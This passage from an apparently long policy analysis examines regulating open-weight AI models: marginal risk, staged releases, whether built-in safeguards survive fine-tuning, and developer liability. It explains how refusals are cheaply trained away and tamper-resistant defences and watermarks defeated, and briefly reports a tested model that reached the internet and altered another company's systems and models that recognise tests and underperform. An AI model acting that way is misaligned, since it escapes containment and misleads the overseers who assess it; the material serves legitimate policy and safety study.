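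A legislature can require a developer to look hard for dangerous abilities, but it can't reasonably require proof that there are none, because even a thorough test leaves doubt. The taxonomy quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In February 2026, Anthropic conceded that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

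### Marginal risk and its limits

Most release decisions, including the one on gpt-oss, rely on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what already exists. Suppose that 1,000 criminals a year try to break into hospital networks, and 20 succeed with existing tools. If tests of a tampered copy of a new model suggest that 22 would succeed with it, the marginal risk of publishing the model is two break-ins a year. But if a rival has already published an equally capable model, 22 criminals will succeed either way, and the marginal risk is close to zero.

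*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) developed this approach for open models. As *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises it, an analyst specifies the threat, identifies the existing risk and defences, presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainty. The first paper found weak evidence of added risk for several kinds of misuse. That year NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, similarly found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government keep monitoring.

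A developer can make the added risk look smaller by choosing a more capable model as the baseline. In biology, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get by tricking the hosted model. Attackers using the real service have to get past its safeguards and may lose their accounts, so a model that adds little risk compared with the unrestricted o3 could add more compared with the hosted version. The comparison with other open models avoids this problem.

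A more serious objection is that small increases add up. Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds no more than two hospital break-ins a year. Ten releases that each add two would raise the number of criminals who succeed each year from 20 to 40, although every company has obeyed the rule. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and says that companies or regulators must first set a stable limit on tolerable risk. Wallace and colleagues also warn developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

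A limit on total risk prevents the small risks from each release from adding up indefinitely, but it is unfair to companies that publish later. If the regulator set the limit at 30 break-ins, the first five companies could publish and the sixth could not, even if its model were no more dangerous than theirs. The limit would also require a reliable estimate of total risk, which nobody has for real attacks. Still, a legislature needs some limit, even a rough one, because a rule that considers only marginal risk would let the total keep growing. Better defences would allow further releases by reducing the number of criminals who succeed.

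### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 tries to take the total into account. Its authors work for Z.ai and for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. They assess a release along four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and under what oversight
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, from criminals to faulty modifications
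- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do without its safeguards
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand and recover from the harm

The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of that danger society can absorb. The same model might therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable later, once hospitals have repaired their software.

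The framework sets lower thresholds for open weights than for hosted models, because a developer that releases the weights loses controls that would otherwise reduce some of the danger. An ability that is acceptable in a hosted model may therefore be too dangerous to release in an open-weight one. Testers must also account for any abilities a well-resourced attacker could add through fine-tuning.

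The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if others strip the model's safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends release until a new assessment. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, only hosts, defenders and other outsiders can still reduce the harm.

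The zones give developers a useful order of decisions but would be hard to enforce as law. By design, the framework uses a "holistic judgment" on the four dimensions instead of a separate test for each, so a regulator would struggle to prove that a company should have chosen yellow instead of green. A statute would need at least one measurable trigger, such as a tampered copy outperforming every published model on a dangerous task. The framework also recommends that developers test again after any material change in training, tools or release method.

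### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai tried a staged release before the framework appeared. On August 14, 2026, it announced that it would withhold GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), selected security partners received access in controlled settings. In eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

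Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, but its hacking skill grew "faster than we expected", according to the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*. The model scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning real flaws into working attacks. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored 24.4 percent, and the best closed model in the comparison scored 78 percent.

Both GLM models share the same base, and the whole improvement came from further training. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so a team with Z.ai's skill, data and computers could in principle have produced the same hacking ability from them. A year earlier, OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss better at hacking had barely worked. A worst-case test may therefore underestimate what a better-equipped team could add, and its result may become outdated as training methods improve.

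The delay was probably too short to help defenders much. By the announcement, Z.ai's models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. news.baeke.info (2026) reports that the company had disclosed 53 of them and was keeping the other 2,383 confidential, as researchers normally do while maintainers prepare fixes. Volunteers could hardly fix thousands of flaws in two weeks, and attackers with the weights might find many of the same ones.

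Z.ai then published the weights. The model card gives detailed scores for coding and hacking but no results from the safety tests, so outsiders can't judge what the company learned or what result would have made it wait longer. By contrast, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for access to their most capable hacking models, with no planned end to the restriction. A law based on the GLM-5.3 release would need to require a waiting period, as well as a public summary of the safety test results and conditions for ending the delay.

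### Opening access in stages

Two weeks before Z.ai's announcement, the American company Thinking Machines had proposed a more gradual approach. It had published the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was holding back the weights of a smaller version until it finished testing.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recommends choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. Defenders would get early access to a hosted model so they could repair their systems. Vetted defenders could also fine-tune it on the company's servers, and vetted safety researchers could examine its internal workings. The public would then get monitored access, which would show the company how people try to misuse the model. The company could then publish the weights, but it does not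 treat publication as automatic.

Hosted fine-tuning is the most useful alternative to simply hosting a model or publishing it. Customers can adapt the model with their own data while the company keeps the weights, watches for misuse and can withdraw access. They get much of the flexibility of an open model, but not the privacy or the independence from a supplier. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it would benefit if developers and regulators favoured this option.

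Thinking Machines' own tests of Inkling were less demanding than OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. Four outside organisations examined the model, and the company fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests. It found no material added risk over existing open models. But the training it describes was meant only to stop the copies from refusing, not to make them better at biology or hacking. That may be enough for a model well behind the frontier, but it would be a weak test for one near it.

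Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not settled what evidence should justify each step, what should halt the process or how to measure society's readiness, but it has promised a more detailed framework. Until someone answers these questions, a law can require a developer to release in stages and explain each decision to move on, but it would be hard to tell whether the developer had moved too soon.

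### Who checks the tests

A developer that wants to publish has a reason to stop testing early. Outsiders who repeat its tests after publication can expose a mistake but not undo it, so independent testers need access to the weights, or at least permission to fine-tune the model, before publication. They can work on the developer's own machines to reduce the risk of theft.

In August 2026 the US government left open models out of its new voluntary review of AI models' hacking skills. Tech Brew suggests that one likely reason is that anyone could remove an open model's safeguards after the review. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke*, defends the exclusion. It argues that reviewers can examine a closed model as a defined product under its developer's control, whereas an open one begins "a different life"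 after publication.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies with the example of Meta, which offered Muse Spark 1.1 as a closed model and planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. It would make no sense to test version 1.2 less rigorously when more people could obtain it. MacCarthy is right, because the ease of tampering doesn't justify skipping the review. The review should instead account for tampering, since reviewers can remove the refusals themselves before testing.

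The tests can also cause harm. During a test of Muse Spark 1.1, a mistake by an outside testing firm gave the model access to the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. A duty to test a model's hacking ability should therefore include a duty to contain the model, whether the developer or a contractor runs the test.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Tse and colleagues warn that advanced models increasingly do this and exploit loopholes in the tests. If a model underperforms on a test, its developer may miss an ability that an attacker later brings out by fine-tuning the published weights. Testers are probably more likely to find such an ability if they train the model to score as high as possible than if they only ask it questions. They can also examine its internal workings for signs that it has recognised the test. Neither method is certain to work,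 so developers should have to report such signs along with the scores.

### What delay and blocking achieve

A delay does less harm if customers can use the hosted version in the meantime. It mainly affects people who need the weights themselves, such as researchers and organisations with confidential data. The harm grows quickly with the length of the delay, because models soon become outdated. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 100 days after it published Kimi K3's, so a three-month delay would have held K3 back until its successor was almost ready. A fixed waiting period for every model would therefore be wasteful. The right length also depends on the type of danger, since software defences are quicker to build than biological ones.

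Blocking publication can prevent more harm than delaying it, but how much depends on what other companies publish. In the hospital example, blocking the new model prevents two break-ins a year. The block prevents one break-in on average if a foreign rival publishes an equivalent model after six months, and a third of one if the rival does so after two.

By this reasoning, blocking Amazon's Ergo would have achieved little in most fields, because the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available for download. A block would matter more if an American company's model were well ahead of every Chinese model, or had a particular biological skill that the Chinese models lacked. Officials would need test results to recognise either case, which is a reason to require tests even if they seldom use the power to block.

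MacCarthy argues that a ban would be useful even if models are released abroad. American law can reach many of the platforms and cloud companies people rely on, so a ban could make a dangerous model harder to find and unattractive to ordinary companies, much as laws against other illegal material do. That might stop casual misuse, but not misuse by a well-funded criminal group or a foreign government.

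MacCarthy therefore wants the United States to require safety testing of all models as a condition of access to its market, and to seek an agreement with China on the most dangerous ones. Market access would give the United States little influence over a laboratory that releases its weights for free and earns its revenue in its own country.

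## Which safeguards stay in the weights after others modify them?

A developer can also build safeguards into the model itself before publishing it. A safeguard that survived modification would be present in every copy, including those on computers no regulator can see, so a law requiring one would be very useful. At present, though, people who modify models can cheaply undo most built-in safeguards. The main exception is keeping dangerous material out of the training data, which has worked well for biology in small models but hasn't been shown to work for hacking.

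### Training a model to refuse

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of what it has learned in place.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compares open-weight models with copies whose refusals the researchers had removed. It covers two families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with models ranging from half a billion to 405 billion weights. For each version, it measures the share of exam questions on weapons-related science answered correctly and the share of openly dangerous requests the model complies with. Multiplying the two shares gives a rough score for the help an attacker could get. A model that answers 80 percent of the questions correctly scores 0.04 if it complies with 5 percent of the requests, and 0.76 if it complies with 95 percent.

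Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5 percent of dangerous biology requests, while the altered copies complied with up to 95 percent. Removing the refusals barely affected the models' knowledge of biology, and larger models knew more, with the smallest Llama answering about 55 percent of questions correctly and the largest 85 percent. The gap between the original and altered versions therefore grew with size. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so a regulator who tested only those would have missed the trend. The score is a proxy, since a model that passes an exam may still give poor advice on a real attack. The models also had only ordinary safeguards, which were not designed to resist tampering.

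Users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can erode them, so a hospital that fine-tunes its model to write discharge letters may make it less cautious without knowing it.

Developers still report refusal rates prominently. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the American company's first open-weight model, with 501 billion weights. In an outside test, Beam refused 64.6 percent of high-risk biology requests, the second-highest rate among 13 open-weight models. Ten of the others refused less than 36 percent. These figures matter mainly for the many people who will use Beam without modifying it.

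### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Unlearning means training a finished model to lose its knowledge of a chosen subject. One well-known version, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of that subject. Developers like unlearning because they can apply it after the expensive main training. But Tse and colleagues conclude that unlearning tends to hide dangerous knowledge rather than remove it, and further training can bring it back.

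Tamper-resistant training tries to prevent that. The developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights until the safeguard survives it. In August 2024, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* presented a method called TAR as the first to withstand rigorous attack, with safeguards that lasted through hundreds of steps of further training. A step is one small update of the weights after a batch of examples. The paper suggested that such safeguards could help open-weight models comply with regulation.

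Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and a similar defence before the end of the year. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, Qi's team found that small changes in an attacker's training settings could defeat such safeguards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that TAR also made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

The inventors of a defence choose which attacks to test, while a real attacker needs only one that they missed. Casper and colleagues found that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other researchers attack them, the best defences last several hundred steps. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", because researchers use different attacks and measures. It offers a common set of tests and applies nine attacks to 21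 open-weight models. A law that accepted a developer's own figure for how long a safeguard lasts would probably be accepting an overestimate.

### Filtering the training data

If a model never learned a subject, an attacker has to train it on that subject, which takes good training material as well as computing power. O'Brien and colleagues tested how much harder this makes tampering.

The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed biology material that could help someone make a weapon, such as work on making viruses more infectious. To find this material, they listed technical terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects and flagged any training text that contained at least two of the terms. A strict filter removed every flagged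 text, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9 percent in the final stage. A milder version used a small language model to check the flagged texts in the final stage and kept roughly half of them. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on biology questions without a list of possible answers. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities in tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They then trained the models on the missing biology for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. The models still substantially resisted relearning it, lasting more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles did not revive the dangerous knowledge either, but quickly undid circuit breaking.

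Each ten-thousand-step attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 an hour per chip. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable training text would be harder to get than computing power. The creators of the collection they used spent over $200,000 on it and its tests, even though it was a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons research. Nobody has measured how much a shortage of such text would slow an attacker.

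Filtering also fails when the user supplies the dangerous text. The researchers wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing each answer. The filtered models used the abstracts to answer well, as the unfiltered model did. A model that can search the web might find such text by itself. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied text.

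O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model. This is somewhat reassuring, although a novice may need help to understand the paper. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model trained without material on a subject uses search results as well as a model that has learned the subject.

Filtering seems to work for facts but not for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic language did not consistently resist tampering better than unfiltered models. They suspect that models learn precise scientific knowledge from a few documents but can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, from almost any text.

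### Filtering at the frontier

Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and the evidence that filtering works at that scale is mixed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) gives the best reason for optimism. It filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents, and the effect grew with model size. At 1.8 billion weights, an unfiltered model could match the filtered one on the unwanted subject with about one seven-thousandth of the training computation.

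Filtering was less successful for OpenAI's gpt-oss, where Wallace and colleagues found one form of it ineffective. Casper and colleagues cannot say exactly why results differ, partly because developers seldom disclose how much they filtered. Larger models may also learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses. Even so, Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which filtering made models over ten times more resistant than later training did.

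Reflection AI removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content from Beam's main training text, but postponed filtering for specific dangers until future models. Beam then scored 61 percent on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 open-weight models and about twice the experts' reference score. All 13 models, including gpt-oss, scored higher than the experts, so whatever filtering their developers had done had not removed this knowledge.

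Hacking is a harder case because the same skills serve attack and defence. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) notes, for example, that writing malware resembles writing security tools, and that both draw on ordinary programming. A filter strict enough to remove the skill might also make a model much less useful to programmers. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can work here.

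Recent releases offer little evidence that filtering training data keeps a model from becoming good at hacking. Reflection AI says it excluded attack code, malware and hackers' working methods from Beam's training data, yet Beam outperformed every other Western open-weight model on 50 hacking challenges, though not the leading open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro also did well in British government tests, although Moonshot had removed hacking data from its training. The filters may have helped somewhat, since neither company has published a comparison with the same model trained on unfiltered data. But GLM-5.3 became much better at hacking through further training alone, and a skilled team could presumably achieve a similar improvement in a filtered model that was good at programming.

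### Withholding part of the model

A developer could also train a complete model and publish only the safer part. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes one way to do this. Text on a dangerous subject updates only a reserved set of weights, and the model trains on ordinary text with those weights switched off so that it learns to work without them. The developer sets the reserved weights to zero before release.

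*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to models made of many small sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which process each token. Beam, for instance, has 256 experts. The method trains a few chosen experts on hazardous material and trains the rest to work without them, so that the hazardous knowledge already in the rest fades. The developer can then delete the chosen experts.

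This would let a company offer the complete model to vetted biologists on its own servers and publish the reduced one. It depends on confining the dangerous knowledge to the weights that are removed, since anything that leaks into the other weights will be published too. *Beyond Data Filtering* changed an earlier technique partly to reduce such leaks. As with a filtered model, a user could still supply the missing information in a prompt.

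A developer could also keep some of the model's layers on its own server while users run the rest. The developer could then cut off anyone who misuses the model, but users would lose the independence that makes open weights attractive. Casper and colleagues add that communication with the server slows the model down, and that attackers can easily reconstruct small missing portions of small models. They see the arrangement as a possible stage before full release.

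### Watermarks and fingerprints

A text watermark makes a model slightly favour certain words, in a pattern that a detector can recognise. The developer of an open-weight model has to train this pattern into the weights, because a watermark added on the developer's server doesn't affect copies that other people run.

Researchers have been able to remove watermarks from a model's weights since at least 2023, when *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that fine-tuning on ordinary text was enough. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reported that watermarks also weaken when users shrink a model or merge it with another, and that they fade fastest on the subject a user trains the model for. With the method in *OpenMarkX* (2025), the detector caught 54 percent of marked text after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 17 percent after 1,500. The *OpenStamp*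 (2026) watermark lasted longer than those of three other methods in a similar test, but all four faded.

*OpenMarkX* sets its detector to wrongly flag 1 percent of unmarked text. At that rate, a website checking a million human-written posts would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them as AI-written. If the law required a watermark in the weights, the watermark would therefore provide weak evidence about any single text, and none about text from a model that had lost its watermark.

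Fingerprints identify the model instead of its output. Statistical tests can show with little computation whether two sets of weights share an origin, according to Casper and colleagues, but mapping a whole hosting site would take millions of comparisons. Current methods also work poorly on merged or distilled models. A fingerprint does not make a model less dangerous, but it could help investigators show whose model a criminal had altered.

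### Duties of result, method and disclosure

A law requiring developers to ensure that nobody could restore a model's dangerous abilities would impose a duty of result, which no developer could be sure of fulfilling. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and the Clipper chip had already shown that users could defeat a control built into a product they held. A company could comply only by not publishing capable models.

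A legislature could ask for less, for example that a model stay below a certain biology score after 10,000 steps of specified training. A developer could check this before release, and a regulator could repeat the test. But an attacker with another $100 could train the model for longer than the test did, and companies would have a reason to build safeguards that passed the official test and did little else. If officials had to confirm the result before publication, the rule would also start to resemble a licence, which would raise free-speech problems. Such a standard is at least conceivable for biology, where small filtered models have withstood that much training, but nobody has demonstrated the same resistance for hacking.

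A duty of method requires the developer to take specified steps, such as removing weapons-related biology from its training data. Any company that trains a model from scratch can do this, at a modest cost if the results of *Deep Ignorance* hold for larger models. Because the filtering must happen before training, the duty cannot improve existing models, and a company that builds on another developer's weights cannot filter the data used to train them.

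Breaches of a duty to filter training data are harder to detect, because an inspector cannot tell from the weights which documents the developer left out. A low score on a test of the filtered subject is some evidence of filtering, but unlearning can produce the same score until someone trains the model further. Cryptographers are working on ways to prove what went into a model without revealing the data. Casper and colleagues report that such proofs would take far too much computing for a model trained on trillions of tokens. For now, a regulator would need inspectors who could examine the filter and the developer's records.

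The law should also avoid naming a specific technique. A statute passed in the autumn of 2024 might reasonably have required tamper-resistant training like TAR, and within months it would have forced companies to weaken their models for very little protection. An agency could instead keep a list of accepted methods and update it as the evidence changes.

Disclosure is the easiest duty to meet. The developer would report what it filtered, which attacks it tried on its safeguards, and how much training each safeguard withstood. It could comply even if the safeguards failed at once. Outsiders could check the figures by testing the published weights, and a requirement to report measurements should be easier to defend in court than a requirement to give an opinion about the model's dangers.

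Few companies disclose whether their models' safeguards survive modification. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most downloaded language models of 2025 from ten organisations. Six described choosing training data for safety, one reported tests against tampering, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Some may have taken measures they didn't document.

Disclosure does not make a model harder to alter, and a detailed account of a successful attack could help others repeat it. Regulators could ask for the full procedure in confidence and publish only the type of attack, its cost and the result. A disclosure duty lowers risk only if someone acts on the findings. For instance, a developer might filter its data before training the next model, or a regulator might notice that a safeguard fails after $100 of computing.

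## What can a developer be made to do, or pay for, after publication?

After publishing a model's weights, a developer still has a website, staff, records, usually money, and more knowledge than anyone else of how it trained the model. A legislature can impose duties involving any of these, but none of them gives the developer control over other people's copies.

### Duties that remain possible

American product law already treats warning customers and recalling goods as separate duties. In 1998, the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many US courts follow, set out when a seller should warn about a danger it discovers after the sale. The danger must be substantial and serious enough to justify the cost of a warning, and the seller must be able to identify the people at risk and reach them with advice they can act on. The institute's rule on recalls is much narrower. It generally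 requires a recall only if the government orders one or the seller has already promised one.

An open-weight developer can meet most of the conditions for a warning but often can't identify its users. Some developers ask people to register before downloading, which gives them addresses for those people but not for anyone who gets the file elsewhere. A law requiring registration would bring back something like the download checks of 1996. A notice on the download page and a voluntary mailing list would probably work nearly as well, because people who want warnings will sign up.

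The duties to warn and to publish corrections protect honest users from a faulty model much better than they protect the public from a misused one. A hospital would want to know that its model sometimes writes the wrong dose into discharge letters, and would have good reason to switch to a corrected version, although it might have to repeat its own fine-tuning. A criminal misusing the model would keep the old version.

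A developer can also stop distributing the model. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2, then withdrew the model almost immediately because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Users who had already saved the weights reposted them. Withdrawal still keeps a faulty model away from people who look only at the official page, and it requires very little of the developer.

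Several laws already require developers to report incidents, but developers can only report the ones they hear about. A legislature could improve reporting by requiring developers to publish an address for reports and keep a record of how they handled each one. An inspector could check that a developer had done both, but could not check whether it should have known about an accident at a business it had no contact with.

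Developers can keep their test results, training records and a copy of every version they release. If police seize a computer with an altered model on it, the developer may be able to tell them which release the model came from and what that release could do, but usually not who altered the model. The duty to keep records should last for years after the developer has replaced the model, since people may go on using old copies.

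Monitoring everyone who runs a model is impossible. A developer could add reporting software to the download, but users could remove it.

### The shutdown duty in SB 1047

California's SB 1047 ran into the same problem before legislators narrowed its shutdown duty. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The bill first defined this as stopping the model, with all its copies and derivatives, on every computer in a person's custody, control or possession, but it did not make clear which person it meant. Open-source developers feared that it meant anyone, which would have barred a company from training a covered model it intended to publish.

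Some critics also objected to the idea of a working shutdown mechanism. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone else could delete. Users who choose open weights because no supplier can withdraw them would have the same objection.

The amended duty covered training and the models and derivatives the developer controlled. Inspectors could have tested compliance, and the duty might have helped with a model that misbehaved inside the company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

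The amendment still left developers responsible for altered copies. Another part of the bill required them, before release, to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative unless the modifier had used at least 3 × 10^25 calculations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Removing a model's refusals for a few hundred dollars would have fallen far below that threshold, so the original developer would have had to plan for it.

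Governor Newsom vetoed the bill because it singled out models by size and cost, which he said might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. The shutdown duty was not his reason for the veto.

### A program that nobody could control

In November 2024, a US appeals court decided *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a case about software beyond anyone's control. Tornado Cash pools cryptocurrency from many people, which makes it hard to trace who withdrew what. It runs on "smart contracts", programs on the Ethereum network that carry out transactions automatically. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up the power to change the central contracts. North Korean hackers later laundered hundreds of millions of dollars through the service. The Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, and six users sued.

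The Treasury had relied on a statute that lets the government block foreign "property". The Fifth Circuit held that the unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could own them or keep anyone else from using them, and noted that they kept working despite the sanctions. The judges recognised that the statute had not kept up with the technology but left any change to Congress. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

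This ruling would not prevent Congress from regulating published weights, because the court interpreted one sanctions law and did not announce a constitutional rule. Weights also differ from these smart contracts because somebody controls the machine that holds each downloaded copy. That person can delete the file, and a court can order them to do so if they can be identified. An order to the original developer would still achieve no more than the Treasury's sanctions did.

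Although no one could switch off the Tornado Cash program, its creators were still answerable for their own conduct. In August 2025 a jury convicted one of its founders, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. Storm asked the judge to overturn the verdict.

### Licences that forbid harmful use

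A developer can attach conditions to its weights when it publishes them. Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) let people use and modify a model but prohibit a list of harmful uses. Some companies write their own terms. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids generating pornography and requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement.

Most leading open models have licences that allow almost any use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examines 500 of the top open models and finds that 61.4 percent have permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. About 21 percent, including the Gemma models, have an acceptable-use policy. Developers also change their licence terms between releases. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) describes how DeepSeek restricted the use of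 its V3 model but published R1 under the MIT licence, and how Stable Diffusion, an image generator, went from restrictions to an open-source licence and back.

Restrictions also tend to disappear as people build on a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces the ancestry of about two million models on Hugging Face and compares each derivative's licence with its parent's. The study ranks the licences so that as many changes as possible run in the same direction, and 84 percent of changes fit the ranking. Restrictive licences, including those for Gemma and Llama and several RAILs, hold seven of the first eight places, where changes tend to start, so changes mostly ran from stricter terms to looser ones. The 84 percent figure doesn't show how many derivatives lost their restrictions, because it leaves out those that kept the parent's licence.

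*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed licences one stage further, into finished software. The audit covered 1.6 million models and 140,000 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In 35.5 percent of the cases where developers put a model into an application, they dropped restrictive clauses by adopting a permissive licence. Some of this may be carelessness. The researchers also built a prototype that checks almost 200 kinds of licence clause and could resolve 86.4 percent of the licence conflicts in applications. Such a tool would help programmers who want to follow the terms.

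Even where the terms survive, a developer may struggle to enforce them. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* reports that, as of May 2025, nobody had tested these clauses in court. US courts have enforced open-source software licences through copyright, which binds everyone who copies the work. But copyright requires a human author, and a training program sets a model's weights, so the weights may not be protected. If they aren't, the licence is only a contract, and it may not bind someone who got the file from someone else and never agreed to its terms.

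The developer would also have to bring the case itself, because the victim of a fraud is not a party to the licence. A contract is also unlikely to deter a fraudster who has already broken the criminal law.

A law could easily require developers to include use restrictions, and anyone could check that they had done so. The restrictions might influence companies with legal departments, and they give a host a reason to remove a model. They would add little protection against criminals.

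### Paying for someone else's crime

A developer can be held liable even if it controls no copies of its model. A court can order it to compensate people the model has injured, and that prospect gives it a reason to be careful before publishing.

In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury. Suppose someone downloads a model, trains away its refusals and uses it to break into a hospital's network, and a patient is harmed when the hospital has to postpone an operation. The patient could argue that a reasonable developer would have tested a tampered copy before release, since researchers had shown for years that refusals are cheap to remove. A developer that had run that test, and found that the copy added little to what existing models could do, would have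 a good defence.

Causation is harder to prove. The patient must usually show that the harm would probably not have happened without the developer's carelessness. In the earlier example of marginal risk, 20 criminals a year break into hospitals with existing tools, and 22 do so with the new model. Even if all 22 use the new model, it makes the difference in only two cases. The chance that any particular victim was one of those two is about 9 percent, far below the 50 percent that a civil court normally requires. Every victim could therefore lose, even though the release caused two additional break-ins a year.

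Courts have occasionally relaxed this rule. In 1980, California's Supreme Court let people injured by a pregnancy drug seek damages from its makers in proportion to each maker's market share, because the victims could no longer find out whose pills their mothers had taken. A court could in theory divide responsibility among open-weight developers similarly, but it would need an estimate of how much each model had added to the risk.

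The criminal's part in the harm would be another obstacle for the patient, because a deliberate crime by someone else often ends a defendant's responsibility. The defendant may still be responsible if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless, as when a landlord ignores broken locks in a building that has already been burgled. A developer that publishes a model with exceptional hacking skills and no serious testing might be in the same position. The comparison is much weaker if the model is no better at hacking than a dozen others.

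Manufacturers can often avoid liability if a customer's alteration made the product dangerous, especially if the alteration was unforeseeable. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, has drafted a model product liability bill for US states. Its definition of "substantial alteration" covers changes by someone other than the developer that materially affect what a model can do or how it behaves. Legislators using such a definition would have to decide whether it includes removing a model's refusals. If it does, and such an alteration excuses the developer, the developer could escape liability for a change it should have expected.

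### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers must compensate people injured by a defect in their product, even if they took reasonable care, and they can't exclude this liability in a contract. The directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026.

The directive also makes some cases easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and may presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when a defect also contributed to the harm. The preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a security weakness.

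A claimant would still have to persuade the court that the model was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A determined user can remove the refusals from any current open-weight model, so it is unclear whether this weakness makes a particular model defective.

Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, including injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. In the example above, the patient might have a claim, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover the cost of rebuilding its network.

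Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research would probably qualify. Moonshot's position is less clear because it gives away its weights but sells access to the same models. A court might see the free download as part of that business. The preamble also describes open-source software as having openly shared source code, which many open-weight developers do not fully provide. A company that builds an exempt model into a product it sells is liable for the model's defects.

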